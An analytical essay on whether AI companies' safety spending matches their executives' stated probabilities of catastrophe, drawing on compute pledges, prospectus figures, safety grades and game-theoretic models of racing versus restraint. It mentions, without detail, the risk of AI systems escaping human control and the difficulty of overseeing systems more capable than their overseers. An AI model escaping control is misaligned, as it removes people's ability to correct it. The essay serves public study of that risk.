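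The two accounts give different answers when the people in an organisation disagree. If the engineers believe the 10% figure and wrote it into the official report, but the councillors who control the money privately believe 1%, on Lackey's account the council doesn't believe its own report. On Gilbert's account it may, provided the councillors have jointly committed themselves to the report. Lackey's account seems better suited to a dispute about sincerity, because a critic who accuses the council of not meaning what it says cares what the people in charge think, as do critics who call AI companies' warnings marketing.

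Her account also affects which evidence is relevant. A worried engineer's emails show what the engineer believes, but they reveal little about the council unless engineers have a say in the decision. The councillors' private messages would be better evidence. A small budget is weaker evidence about a council than about a single person, because it could also result from a split vote.

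## What AI developers say about the risk and what they spend on safety

In September 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told an Axios summit in Washington that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly" with AI. A year later Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems act in line with human intentions and values), put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Critics compare such estimates with what the companies spend on safety, and make the same complaint as the resident below the dam. The comparison is difficult because the estimates describe different disasters and there is no agreed definition of safety spending.

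### What the estimates cover

Amodei's phrase could cover more than extinction. In a 2023 podcast interview, he put the chance of a catastrophe on the scale of human civilisation at 10–25%, counting both people misusing AI and AI escaping human control. If his 2025 figure of 25% also counts both, it includes disasters that most people would survive, and his estimate for extinction alone would be lower.

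Hubinger's figure covers only extinction. "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade," he wrote in a post quoted by International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*. With about 8 billion people alive, a 10% chance of extinction means 800 million expected deaths. He added that current models are not an extinction threat, but that Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

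According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, has put the risk as high as 20%. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment research at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and says that most people could then die. Converting his warning into an overall probability would require knowing how likely he thinks it is that someone will build superintelligence that way.

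Axios points out that inside an AI laboratory, a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The dam engineers, by contrast, could look up how often similar dams had failed. But uncertainty doesn't make the risk small. Someone who finds 1% and 19% equally plausible should act on the average, 10%.

### Personal views and company positions

Hubinger qualified his figure with the word "personally", and the other figures are personal estimates too. On Lackey's account of group belief, such estimates are still evidence of what a company believes if they come from people with authority over the matter. Amodei clearly has that authority at Anthropic, and so does Musk at xAI.

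Anthropic's most formal statement is the prospectus it filed on 26 October 2026, before selling shares to the public. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, the company warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people misuse or weaponise AI systems, or let them act with a high degree of autonomy. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, and plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety. A company can list a danger without giving it much weight, so both descriptions can be right. A prospectus is also weak evidence of belief, because companies list risks broadly, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

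OpenAI wrote in July 2023 that superintelligence could lead to human extinction. Two months earlier, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also signed it. The signatories agreed that the risk deserves attention, but not on how large it is. More recently, OpenAI's chief scientist argued that no laboratory should keep scaling up at maximum speed, according to Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026).

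Hassabis told the podcaster Lex Fridman in 2025 that the risk was "definitely non-zero", but declined to give a number. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", also without giving a number. Critics can therefore compare spending at Anthropic and xAI with a definite estimate of the risk, but they have much less to compare it with at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. As a result, companies that are candid about the risk are easier to accuse of inconsistency.

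### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Hubinger gave his estimate in reply to Jacob Coxon, a mathematician who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. In a post that drew more than 110 million views, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives express more fear in private than to the press.

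Coxon thought that many people at OpenAI had not taken in what was at stake. He wrote that people at Anthropic understood it well but believed they had to develop the technology first because nobody else would act responsibly.

Many people dismissed Hubinger's reply as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from selling shares. This explanation doesn't fit Coxon well. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that he left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher share price. His resignation is good evidence that he believes what he says, but weaker evidence of what the executives believe, because his account of their private fears is second-hand.

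Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried about what the company would do as the pressure to win increased. His resignation therefore supports the claim that people at Anthropic believe in the danger, but it is little evidence of how much the company spends on preventing it.

### OpenAI's percentages

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new "superalignment" team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, for use over four years. The team was supposed to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had never given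 the team the 20% and had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

Even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share of its computing power would have shrunk as the company grew. If OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023 and had 1,000 by the end of the four years, the team's 20 units would then be only 2% of the total.

In August 2026, OpenAI said its new safety monitoring requires about 20% more computing power, as reported by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. This figure is unrelated to the 20% in the pledge. If a job takes 100 units of computing power and monitoring adds 20, monitoring accounts for 20 of the 120 units, or about 17%. That would be its share of all OpenAI's computing power only if the company monitored everything it ran with the same overhead.

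In September 2026, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said that 5–10% of the company's computing power had moved to safety. This figure describes an increase, so if safety work already used 5%, the total would now be 10–15%. Chen's figure might also include the new monitoring, so adding the two figures together could count the same computing power twice.

### Anthropic's accounts

Anthropic's prospectus gave outsiders their best view yet of its finances. The table shows how the company used its computing power in the first half of 2026, based on figures and estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*.

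| Use | Cost, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion |
| Free access to Claude, Anthropic's AI model | at most $0.64 billion |
| Training, research and internal use | at least $5.93 billion |
| Total | $8.95 billion |

This breakdown doesn't list safety separately. The $5.93 billion presumably includes the cost of any computing power that Anthropic used for alignment research, along with the cost of training more capable models. The company describes its computing power as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it decides what to use it for.

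Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $807 billion over the coming decade on computing power, chips and data centres, according to a New York Times tally cited in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*, although some of the agreements are conditional. The total includes at least $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036 and up to $120.5 billion to Musk's SpaceXAI by 2029. Tom's Hardware estimates that the five largest deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year, more than twice Anthropic's annualized mid-2026 revenue.

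The $807 billion in commitments overlaps with whatever Anthropic spends on safety, because the company can use the new chips for alignment experiments as well as for products. The two amounts therefore can't be compared as if they were separate. The commitments show that Anthropic is betting on very rapid growth, which is relevant if that growth is itself dangerous, but not how it will divide the computing power between the two uses.

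Anthropic's legal form doesn't set a minimum for safety spending. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a public benefit corporation must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

### Six weeks and a hundred people

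On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. He wrote that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that the company wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The Indian Express had reported in October that the company's prospectus disclosed a delay in training a powerful model over security concerns, so investors had some warning.

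Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic moved the start of pretraining from November to January. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees, mostly from teams that train and run its models, to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

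The transfers are better evidence of effort than a promise would be, because the company gave up the product work those employees would otherwise have done. But the announcement gives only how many people moved, not what share of the technical staff they were. A hundred people would be 10% of a technical staff of 1,000 but 2% of one of 5,000.

The loss from the delay is even harder to measure. It won't appear as safety spending in any budget, and Anthropic doesn't have to leave its chips idle for six weeks. It could use some of the spare capacity to serve customers, who want more computing power than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware. The main loss would then be ground against competitors. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart, and where Chinese models are generally 6–12 months behind American ones.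 Anthropic would therefore give up between about an eighth and a quarter of the lead over China, unless Chinese companies slow down too.

Anthropic's restricted clusters should make it harder for criminals or hostile governments to steal a dangerous model, but they also keep the company's trade secrets from its rivals. An accountant could reasonably count their cost as safety spending, ordinary security spending, or some of each.

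### Counting publications

Outsiders can't see the companies' accounts, so they have to rely on what the companies publish. For *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. The OpenAI posts went back to 2016 and the Anthropic posts to 2021, but the DeepMind index went back only to 2023.

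Finke gave each title to one of Google's Gemini models, which estimated the probabilities that the publication was about safety, capabilities, or something else. He rounded the probability of safety to yes or no, then fitted a curve for each company to show how the share of safety publications had changed.

OpenAI's share was rising and Google DeepMind's seemed to be rising slightly. Anthropic's had fallen steadily, which surprised Finke most. He concluded that its reputation as "the safety company" mostly comes from what it published around 2023. He also suggested a more innocent explanation for the decline, that the teams working on products such as Claude Code had begun to publish more.

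A commenter on Finke's post pointed out that he had not included Anthropic's separate alignment blog, where the company publishes much of its safety research. The omission might account for some of the decline. Finke agreed that he would have to add the blog in a new version. The uncertainty ranges for the three companies also overlapped or nearly did, so the count is a poor basis for ranking them.

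A more serious problem is that companies keep most of their work on making frontier models more capable secret but are often willing to publish safety research. Suppose a company has 100 research projects, 10 of them on safety. If it publishes all 10 but only 5 of the other 90, safety makes up 10% of its projects and 67% of its publications. Google DeepMind also publishes a lot of scientific research that has little to do with its Gemini models, which lowers safety's share of its publications.

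Finke says his count is accurate but doubts how well it reflects what he wanted to know. He acknowledges that it gives a short blog post the same weight as a major paper. He also says he thinks safety's share should be very high. His method can detect a large change in what a company chooses to talk about, but it can't measure how the company divides its money.

### The AI Safety Index

Finke recommends a broader assessment, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, sorted into six areas. They used public documents and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies returned. Seven outside experts gave each company a grade from A+ to F in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades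 within each area, then averaged the six area grades to get each company's overall grade.

The table shows each company's overall grade and its grade for "existential safety", which covers its plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.

| Company | Overall | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
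| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The existential safety grades are more relevant than the overall grades to the risks that Amodei and Hubinger describe. Existential safety counts for only a sixth of the overall grade, which also covers areas such as user privacy, watermarking and whistleblowing policies. A company could therefore raise its overall grade substantially without doing anything to reduce the risk of extinction.

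xAI has perhaps the widest gap between words and grades. Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, yet the institute reports no evidence of a meaningful safety team at his company. xAI also failed to return the questionnaire, and companies that disclose little tend to get low grades. The institute admits that it often can't tell a company that does little from one that says little, and that it can't check whether what companies report is true.

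The institute campaigns on the issue it is assessing. Its stated goal is to reduce large-scale risks from technology, and in 2023 it organised an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. These are two of the 37 indicators, and the reviewers were free to ignore them, but the institute also chose the reviewers.

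None of the indicators measures a company's total spending on safety. Reviewers judged whether companies test their models, publish research and have credible plans, all of which might matter more than the amount spent. A company could spend billions on a hopeless plan and still deserve an F. The grades are a better guide than spending to whether a company is prepared, but a critic can't use them to judge whether its spending is proportionate to the risk.

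### One company, nine percentages

Even someone who could see all of a company's accounts would have to decide what to count. Consider an invented company that spends $10 billion a year. It spends $5 billion on research and development, made up of $4 billion for computing power and $1 billion for staff. Another $3 billion pays for the computing power that serves customers, and the remaining $2 billion goes to sales and administration. Three kinds of work within the research budget might count as safety:

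- Research on controlling future AI systems costs $100 million, including $60 million for computing power.
- Testing for dangerous abilities and monitoring the company's own AI systems costs $200 million, including $140 million for computing power.
- Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests costs $700 million, including $500 million for computing power.

The table shows safety's share under three definitions. Each figure in the computing column is only the computing part of the cost, divided by the company's $7 billion total for computing power.

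| What counts as safety | Share of all costs | Share of computing power | Share of research budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control research only | 1% | 0.9% | 2% |
| Control research, testing and monitoring | 3% | 2.9% | 6% |
| All three kinds of work | 10% | 10% | 20% |

An AI company could spend a fifth of its research budget on safety but less than 1% of its computing power, so the company and a critic could truthfully cite figures that differ by a factor of more than 20. A critic who compares safety's share of research spending at one company with its share of all costs at another could easily rank the two in the wrong order.

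Training models to follow instructions is the hardest item to classify. It makes models safer in some ways, but it also makes them better products, and the company would pay for it even if it saw no risk of catastrophe. Monitoring is similarly hard to classify, because customers don't want an AI system that deletes their files.

The right definition of safety spending depends on what the critic wants to know. A critic asking whether the company believes its own warnings should count mainly the work it would not have done for profit, since the rest would look the same if the warnings were insincere. This critic might use the 1%. A critic asking whether the world is getting enough protection should count everything that lowers the risk, whatever the motive, and might use something closer to the 10%.

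Spending on AI's other social effects can further confuse the comparison. According to Hindustan Times, Anthropic's prospectus includes a $200 million commitment to study how AI changes economies and societies. This research may be worth funding, but it would do little to stop an AI system from escaping human control, so it shouldn't count as effort against extinction.

### A third of the research budget

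The best-known proposal for how much to spend on safety comes from *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and 23 co-authors published in Science in 2024. They called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Three of the co-authors, Tegan Maharaj, Stuart Russell and David Krueger, later served on the Future of Life Institute's panel of seven reviewers.

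Bengio and his colleagues argue that people are putting vast resources into making AI more powerful and far less into making it safe. They cite an estimate that only 1–3% of AI publications are about safety. They also argue that nobody yet knows how to make very capable systems reliably safe, and that some problems, such as overseeing systems that can outperform their overseers, will need research breakthroughs. Breakthroughs take time, so companies need to start funding the research before dangerous systems exist.

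This is a good argument for spending much more, but it doesn't justify a third rather than a tenth or a half. Jones's model compares the cost of safety with the lives it might save, whereas Bengio and his colleagues don't calculate what the extra money would achieve. If there are too few trained safety researchers to hire, a company that raised its share from 2% to 33% in one year might waste much of the increase.

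A clear advantage of tying safety spending to research spending is that safety spending has to grow as quickly as the research that makes it necessary. OpenAI's 2023 pledge lacked this link because it promised a share of the computing power the company had already secured. A third of the invented company's research budget would be about $1.67 billion, and the company would fall $670 million short of that even under the broadest definition of safety.

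At Anthropic, a third of the computing cost of training, research and internal use would have been at least $2 billion in the first half of 2026. Including researchers' salaries would raise that target, and excluding any internal use that wasn't research would lower it. Anthropic could also get closer to the target without doing any more safety work, by counting more of its ordinary model training as safety. A one-third rule would therefore need an agreed definition of safety spending and an auditor with access to the company's records of how it uses its chips.

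## Whether AI developers' spending is consistent with their stated beliefs

Better accounts of what AI companies spend on safety would not settle how much people who believe in a serious risk of catastrophe ought to spend. Some critics think such people should stop building more powerful AI altogether. Others think the companies warn of catastrophe to attract investors or shape the law. Defenders of the companies reply that a worried developer does more good by continuing to build AI than by leaving it to less careful rivals.

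### The case for stopping

*Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book on superintelligence, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with bridge engineers, who generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. The 10–25% chance of catastrophe that Amodei gave in 2023 is at least 10,000 times as high. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that the government would immediately close a bridge that had a 10–25% chance of killing even one person.

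Some critics want AI developers to pause dangerous work until it is safe, rather than spend on safety in proportion to the risk. Similarly, an engineer who learns that her bridge has a 10% chance of collapsing keeps traffic off it until it is sound instead of raising the safety budget to 10%. According to Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, thinks the top companies should avoid using their computing power to improve their models, and that employees who work on scaling "are doing something wrong". A company could follow this advice and still sell the models it already has.

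The bridge comparison works best when the engineer controls whether anyone crosses. Company leaders say they don't have that control, because if they don't build a bridge, another firm will build a worse one and people will cross it. In that case, a careful engineer might do some good by building the better bridge. But people would also expect her to tell the authorities that both bridges are dangerous and ask them to close the road.

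The case for stopping also depends on how high the estimated risk is. Soares and Yudkowsky think superintelligence will lead to disaster no matter who builds it, so a developer's care would make almost no difference. Someone who puts the risk at 15% may think care makes a large difference. A critic who accepts the companies' lower figures therefore needs a separate argument that stopping would help.

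Soares and Yudkowsky suspect that some executives don't deeply believe what they say. They use Caplan's phrase "missing mood" for talk of the end of the world without horror or any desperate effort to prevent it. They may be right about some people, but a calm tone is poor evidence of disbelief. The shoppers who offered about as much to save 2,000 birds as to save 200,000 showed no sign of doubting the number.

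### The case that the warnings are marketing

The journalist Nicolas Kayser-Bril wrote *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (2026) for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making. He argues that AI companies direct attention away from present harms and towards possible future ones. He considers this a better method than the one tobacco executives chose when they met in New York in 1953, which was to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research.

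Kayser-Bril's best evidence is from 2023. In March, several executives, including Musk, called for a moratorium on new language models, and none of them observed it. At the time, European lawmakers were negotiating the AI Act and were worried about discrimination and deepfakes. By September, the president of the European Commission was repeating the industry's warning about extinction and praising the industry's voluntary rules. A few months later, she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril doubts that the companies planned this, and thinks they more likely noticed that the warnings were working.

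Ahmed's *Behind the AI 'Extinction' Power Bid* (*Byline Times*, 2026) accuses the companies of using unproven warnings to justify restrictions on smaller rivals and to gain influence over regulation. In this account the companies want laws that suit them, whereas Kayser-Bril argues that they want to avoid strict laws.

The Obsolete Newsletter collected statements by the heads of the largest technology firms in late 2024 and found that Musk was the only current leader among them who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. If talk of extinction were good for business, they should do a lot of it. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the fear overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, compared AI to a microwave oven. Altman and Amodei had both become more cheerful in public as their companies grew.

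Google, OpenAI and Meta also opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which The Obsolete Newsletter calls the first real attempt to make AI safety rules binding in the United States. Their opposition counts against the claim that they wanted regulation, though they may have wanted a different law. It is consistent with Kayser-Bril's view, since companies that hoped to avoid strict rules would have opposed the bill.

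A reader of the newsletter suggested that Altman had used the danger to win support for OpenAI and then played it down once safety threatened profits, and the newsletter's author largely agreed that this could have happened. In 2015 Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. If Anyone Builds It's *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status* points out that when he testified to Congress in 2023, he listed privacy, disinformation and economic effects among his concerns but left out extinction. He would have been unlikely to leave it out if he had wanted to frighten lawmakers into passing a favourable law.

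The companies' treatment of their own staff is also evidence of what they believe. On his blog thezvi, Mowshowitz writes that current employees are discouraged from discussing extinction, mostly by cultural pressure and sometimes by a lack of permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that companies marketing themselves through the danger would not silence the people best placed to describe it. Some employees, like Coxon, have resigned to act on their views. Robert O'Callahan left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already progressing too fast.

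This is better evidence about employees than about executives, who might want to publicize some danger as advertising while controlling the message. But the warnings did not begin as advertising. Goedecke notes in *They really do think AI might kill everyone* that people in the field were writing about the danger in the 2000s, long before companies sold chatbots.

### The case for staying in the race

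Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that refusing to build AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless. Anthropic's answer, which he calls a "race to the top", was to show that a careful company could succeed, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety too. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, so building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

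This defence works only if rivals would probably continue whatever the worried company does, and if the company's presence makes the outcome safer. The first claim is plausible, since several well-funded companies in the United States and China are building similar systems. The second is harder to establish, though some evidence supports it. OpenAI quickly matched Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Anthropic also received the highest grade in the AI Safety Index, although that was only a C+.

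But every strong competitor also gives the others a reason to hurry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models AI companies racing for commercial leadership. In its main scenario, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two companies, 75% with three and 81% with four. A company that joins such a race lowers the overall risk only if it makes AI safer by more than its entry makes it more dangerous.

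Musk gave a version of the defence that doesn't mention safety when he said in 2025 that AI was "happening whether I do it or not" and that he would "rather be a participant" than a spectator. Anyone could say this about joining any dangerous project. Goedecke describes a more serious version, common among researchers, in which the first company to build a superintelligence could stop all the others. Someone who accepts this and trusts her own company has a reason to work as fast as she can. People at other companies can reason the same way, but at most one company can be the safest.

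Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt the claim that American companies have to race because China would otherwise win. OpenAI's founders didn't give that reason at the start. Soares and Yudkowsky argue that people who thought both outcomes would be terrible would at least raise the possibility of a treaty. A worried developer's response to its rivals is therefore a better test of the defence than the fact that it is still building.

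### A game with two companies

Suppose two equally advanced companies must each choose whether to race or slow down. A catastrophe would cost each company 100. Each earns a profit of 2 if they make the same choice. If only one races, it earns 5 and the other earns nothing. The risk of catastrophe is 20% if both race and 19% if only one does.

The table shows one company's expected result, which is its profit minus its expected loss from a catastrophe. The result when both companies slow down depends on how much slowing down improves safety, so the table gives two versions. All the numbers are invented.

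| | Rival slows; joint restraint cuts risk to 5% | Rival slows; joint restraint cuts risk to 18% | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 2 − 5 = −3 | 2 − 18 = −16 | 0 − 19 = −19 |
| Company races | 5 − 19 = −14 | 5 − 19 = −14 | 2 − 20 = −18 |

If the rival races, the company does better by racing too. Slowing alone would cost it 2 in profit and remove one percentage point of risk, which it values at only 1.

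If joint restraint cuts the risk to 5%, the company does better by slowing when its rival slows. This is an assurance game, in which each party prefers restraint only if the other shows it. If joint restraint cuts the risk only to 18%, the company does better by racing whatever its rival does. Both then race and get −18, although both would have got −16 by slowing. This is the prisoner's dilemma that Jones sees in the industry. The assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma when the risk under joint restraint rises above 16%.

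Two executives could therefore agree that racing carries a 20% risk and reasonably behave differently, because they disagree about what slowing down would achieve.

In the assurance game, the company also has to judge the probability q that its rival will slow. Slowing has an expected payoff of 16q − 19 and racing has one of 4q − 18, so slowing is better whenever q is more than 1/12, or about 8%. The threshold is low because slowing when the rival races lowers the company's payoff by only 1, while racing when the rival slows lowers it by 11. An executive who justifies racing by saying "our rivals would continue" therefore needs to be more than about 92% sure that they would.

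A larger prize for winning makes restraint harder. If a lone racer earned more than 16 instead of 5, racing would be the better choice even when joint restraint cut the risk to 5%. Mills reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares at multitrillion-dollar valuations and faced pressure to justify those valuations with steadily better models. A company that believes its own warnings should be wary of making promises to investors that it could keep only by winning a race.

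The loss of 100 covers only what the company itself would lose. Executives who warn of extinction presumably care about other people's deaths too. If they count a catastrophe as a loss of more than 200, the company should slow even when its rival races, because cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth more than the 2 it gives up by slowing. If they count it as a loss of more than 300, the company should slow in both versions, whatever the rival does.

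An executive who counts everyone's lives can therefore defend racing only by claiming that slowing alone would remove almost no risk, or would add some. If the rival is careless and the risk would rise to 22% with only the rival racing, the careful company should keep racing, however much it cares about the victims. The "race to the top" defence depends heavily on such a claim, and the rival may believe the same about the company.

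### What a sincere company would ask for

In the assurance game, neither company wants to break an agreement to slow down, because cheating would lower its payoff from −3 to −14. But the companies lack confidence in each other. A sincere company would offer to slow down if its rivals did, publish evidence of its pace, and let inspectors verify it. It should be willing to give up as much as 15 in payoff for an arrangement that moves both companies from racing to restraint.

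In the prisoner's dilemma, a company gains 2 by breaking its promise, so an agreement needs penalties. If inspectors would catch only half of all cheating, the fine has to be more than 4 to outweigh that gain. A sincere company would ask for a law that bound everyone, including itself, but would pay at most 2 to get it.

Suppose a company publicly warns of a 20% risk but privately thinks all the risks are a hundredth of the stated figures. It expects an outcome worth 1.8 if both companies race and 1.95 if both slow down. Even if joint restraint would remove three-quarters of the risk, the company should give up no more than 0.15 for an agreement. It would willingly sign a statement about the danger but resist intrusive inspections or a binding limit on its own pace.

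Signatures are therefore weak evidence of sincerity, and support for inspections or binding limits is much stronger evidence. But a leading company might welcome rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow, whether or not it believes in the danger. Even a limit on how fast all companies can develop AI could suit the leader, because it could preserve its lead. The clearest sign of sincerity would be the leader accepting a limit that let its rivals catch up.

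### What the companies have done

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Critics can reasonably call this a retreat, but a sincere company could also drop a pledge to slow regardless of what its rivals do. In the two-company game, such a pledge is a mistake for a company that is nearly sure its rival will race and counts only its own losses. After dropping it, a sincere company would have good reason to pledge to slow if its rival does too.

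Amodei made something like that offer seven months later. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that:

1. every frontier company take in outside evaluators, who would check its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models;
2. companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
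3. democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

He also wrote that an extra year or two before models became critically capable could "greatly reduce the risk" if researchers used the time well. For someone who believes this, the situation is much closer to the assurance game than to the prisoner's dilemma, so a sincere believer would emphasize verification, as he does. But the same belief is a reason to slow down first, even if there is only a modest chance that others will follow. Anthropic committed itself only to the outside evaluators, who can report on safety practices but don't limit the company's speed. Its six-week training delay in November went further, but was much shorter than a year or two.

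Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development, and Hassabis and Musk also expressed support. Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That would protect people from misuse of the newest models, but rivals would find it harder to tell how far ahead a company was.

More than 1,300 computer scientists signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI. Signing a letter takes little effort, but the signers asked for the means to check what others are doing, which companies in an assurance game need most.

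On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, it calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to make sure they work, an outside auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI, so signing it doesn't show whether a company believes AI could cause human extinction.

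Legislation is a harder test of whether developers act on their stated beliefs. Three large developers opposed Senate Bill 1047. Outlook India reports that Anthropic's published policy supports giving governments the authority to intervene when a company deploys a dangerous system, and Amodei's November essay proposes principles for legislation. Endorsing principles is easier than supporting a bill with penalties, so the positions the companies' lobbyists take on particular bills are better evidence than either document.

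Governments may not give the companies the rules they ask for. Amodei says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support, and Gan notes that meetings between competitors to set standards may raise antitrust concerns. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown and that Chinese leaders dismissed Amodei's call as a "Cold War playbook". Amodei also wants any slowdown to keep China behind and supports restricting its access to advanced chips. That policy gives China less reason to join an agreement. In the two-company game, each company accepts restraint partly because both earn the same when they slow together.

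### Whether restraint can last without a law

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies that care only about profit and can change how fast they advance at any moment. Safety research advances at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced company is ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk grows with the gap.

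Fudenberg and Koh look for equilibria, which are patterns of behaviour that neither company would gain by abandoning. When the danger is low, the only equilibrium is for both to race. At intermediate levels, they may either race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. When the danger is high enough, constant racing is no longer an equilibrium, but holding back still is. Companies that really believed the risk was very high could therefore restrain each other without a law. Restraint is harder to sustain when a company can hide new capabilities for a time, because it can build a larger lead before its rival responds, and this is a reason to worry about Musk's suggestion.

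Gan is more pessimistic about voluntary restraint. In his race model, three companies each choose once how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. The danger comes during a takeoff period, which lasts from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering until it surpasses human experts in every field. Each company gets the full advantage of finishing sooner, but takes into account only a third of the danger that its speed adds to the industry. When they race, they spend half their computing power on capability research, finish in 18 months and face a 75% chance of catastrophe.

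A common rule chosen to maximise the companies' joint value would lengthen the takeoff period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. But if the companies only promised to follow it, each would gain by speeding up again.

The two models differ mainly in what companies can do about a rival that cheats. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies watch each other and respond, while in Gan's they choose only once. Real companies are in between, because they see their rivals' products but not the AI systems still in development. Outside evaluators could move the industry closer to the conditions in which restraint lasts, if they were allowed to tell other companies what they saw.

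Gan also calculates what happens if only one of the three companies slows to the pace of the common rule. In response, its rivals cut their research from 50% of computing power to 35%. The risk falls by 18 percentage points, from 75% to 57%, though this is only 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves. Most of the fall doesn't depend on the rivals' response. Gan's figures imply that if they kept racing at full speed, the risk would still fall to about 61%, because the restrained company would contribute much less danger.

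One company's restraint lowers the risk by only one point in the two-company game. It achieves much more in Gan's model because he treats each company as a separate source of danger, like three factories that could each explode. If the danger comes mostly from whoever first reaches a certain level of capability, one company's restraint would achieve much less. An executive who says that slowing alone is pointless has to reject Gan's assumption and explain why.

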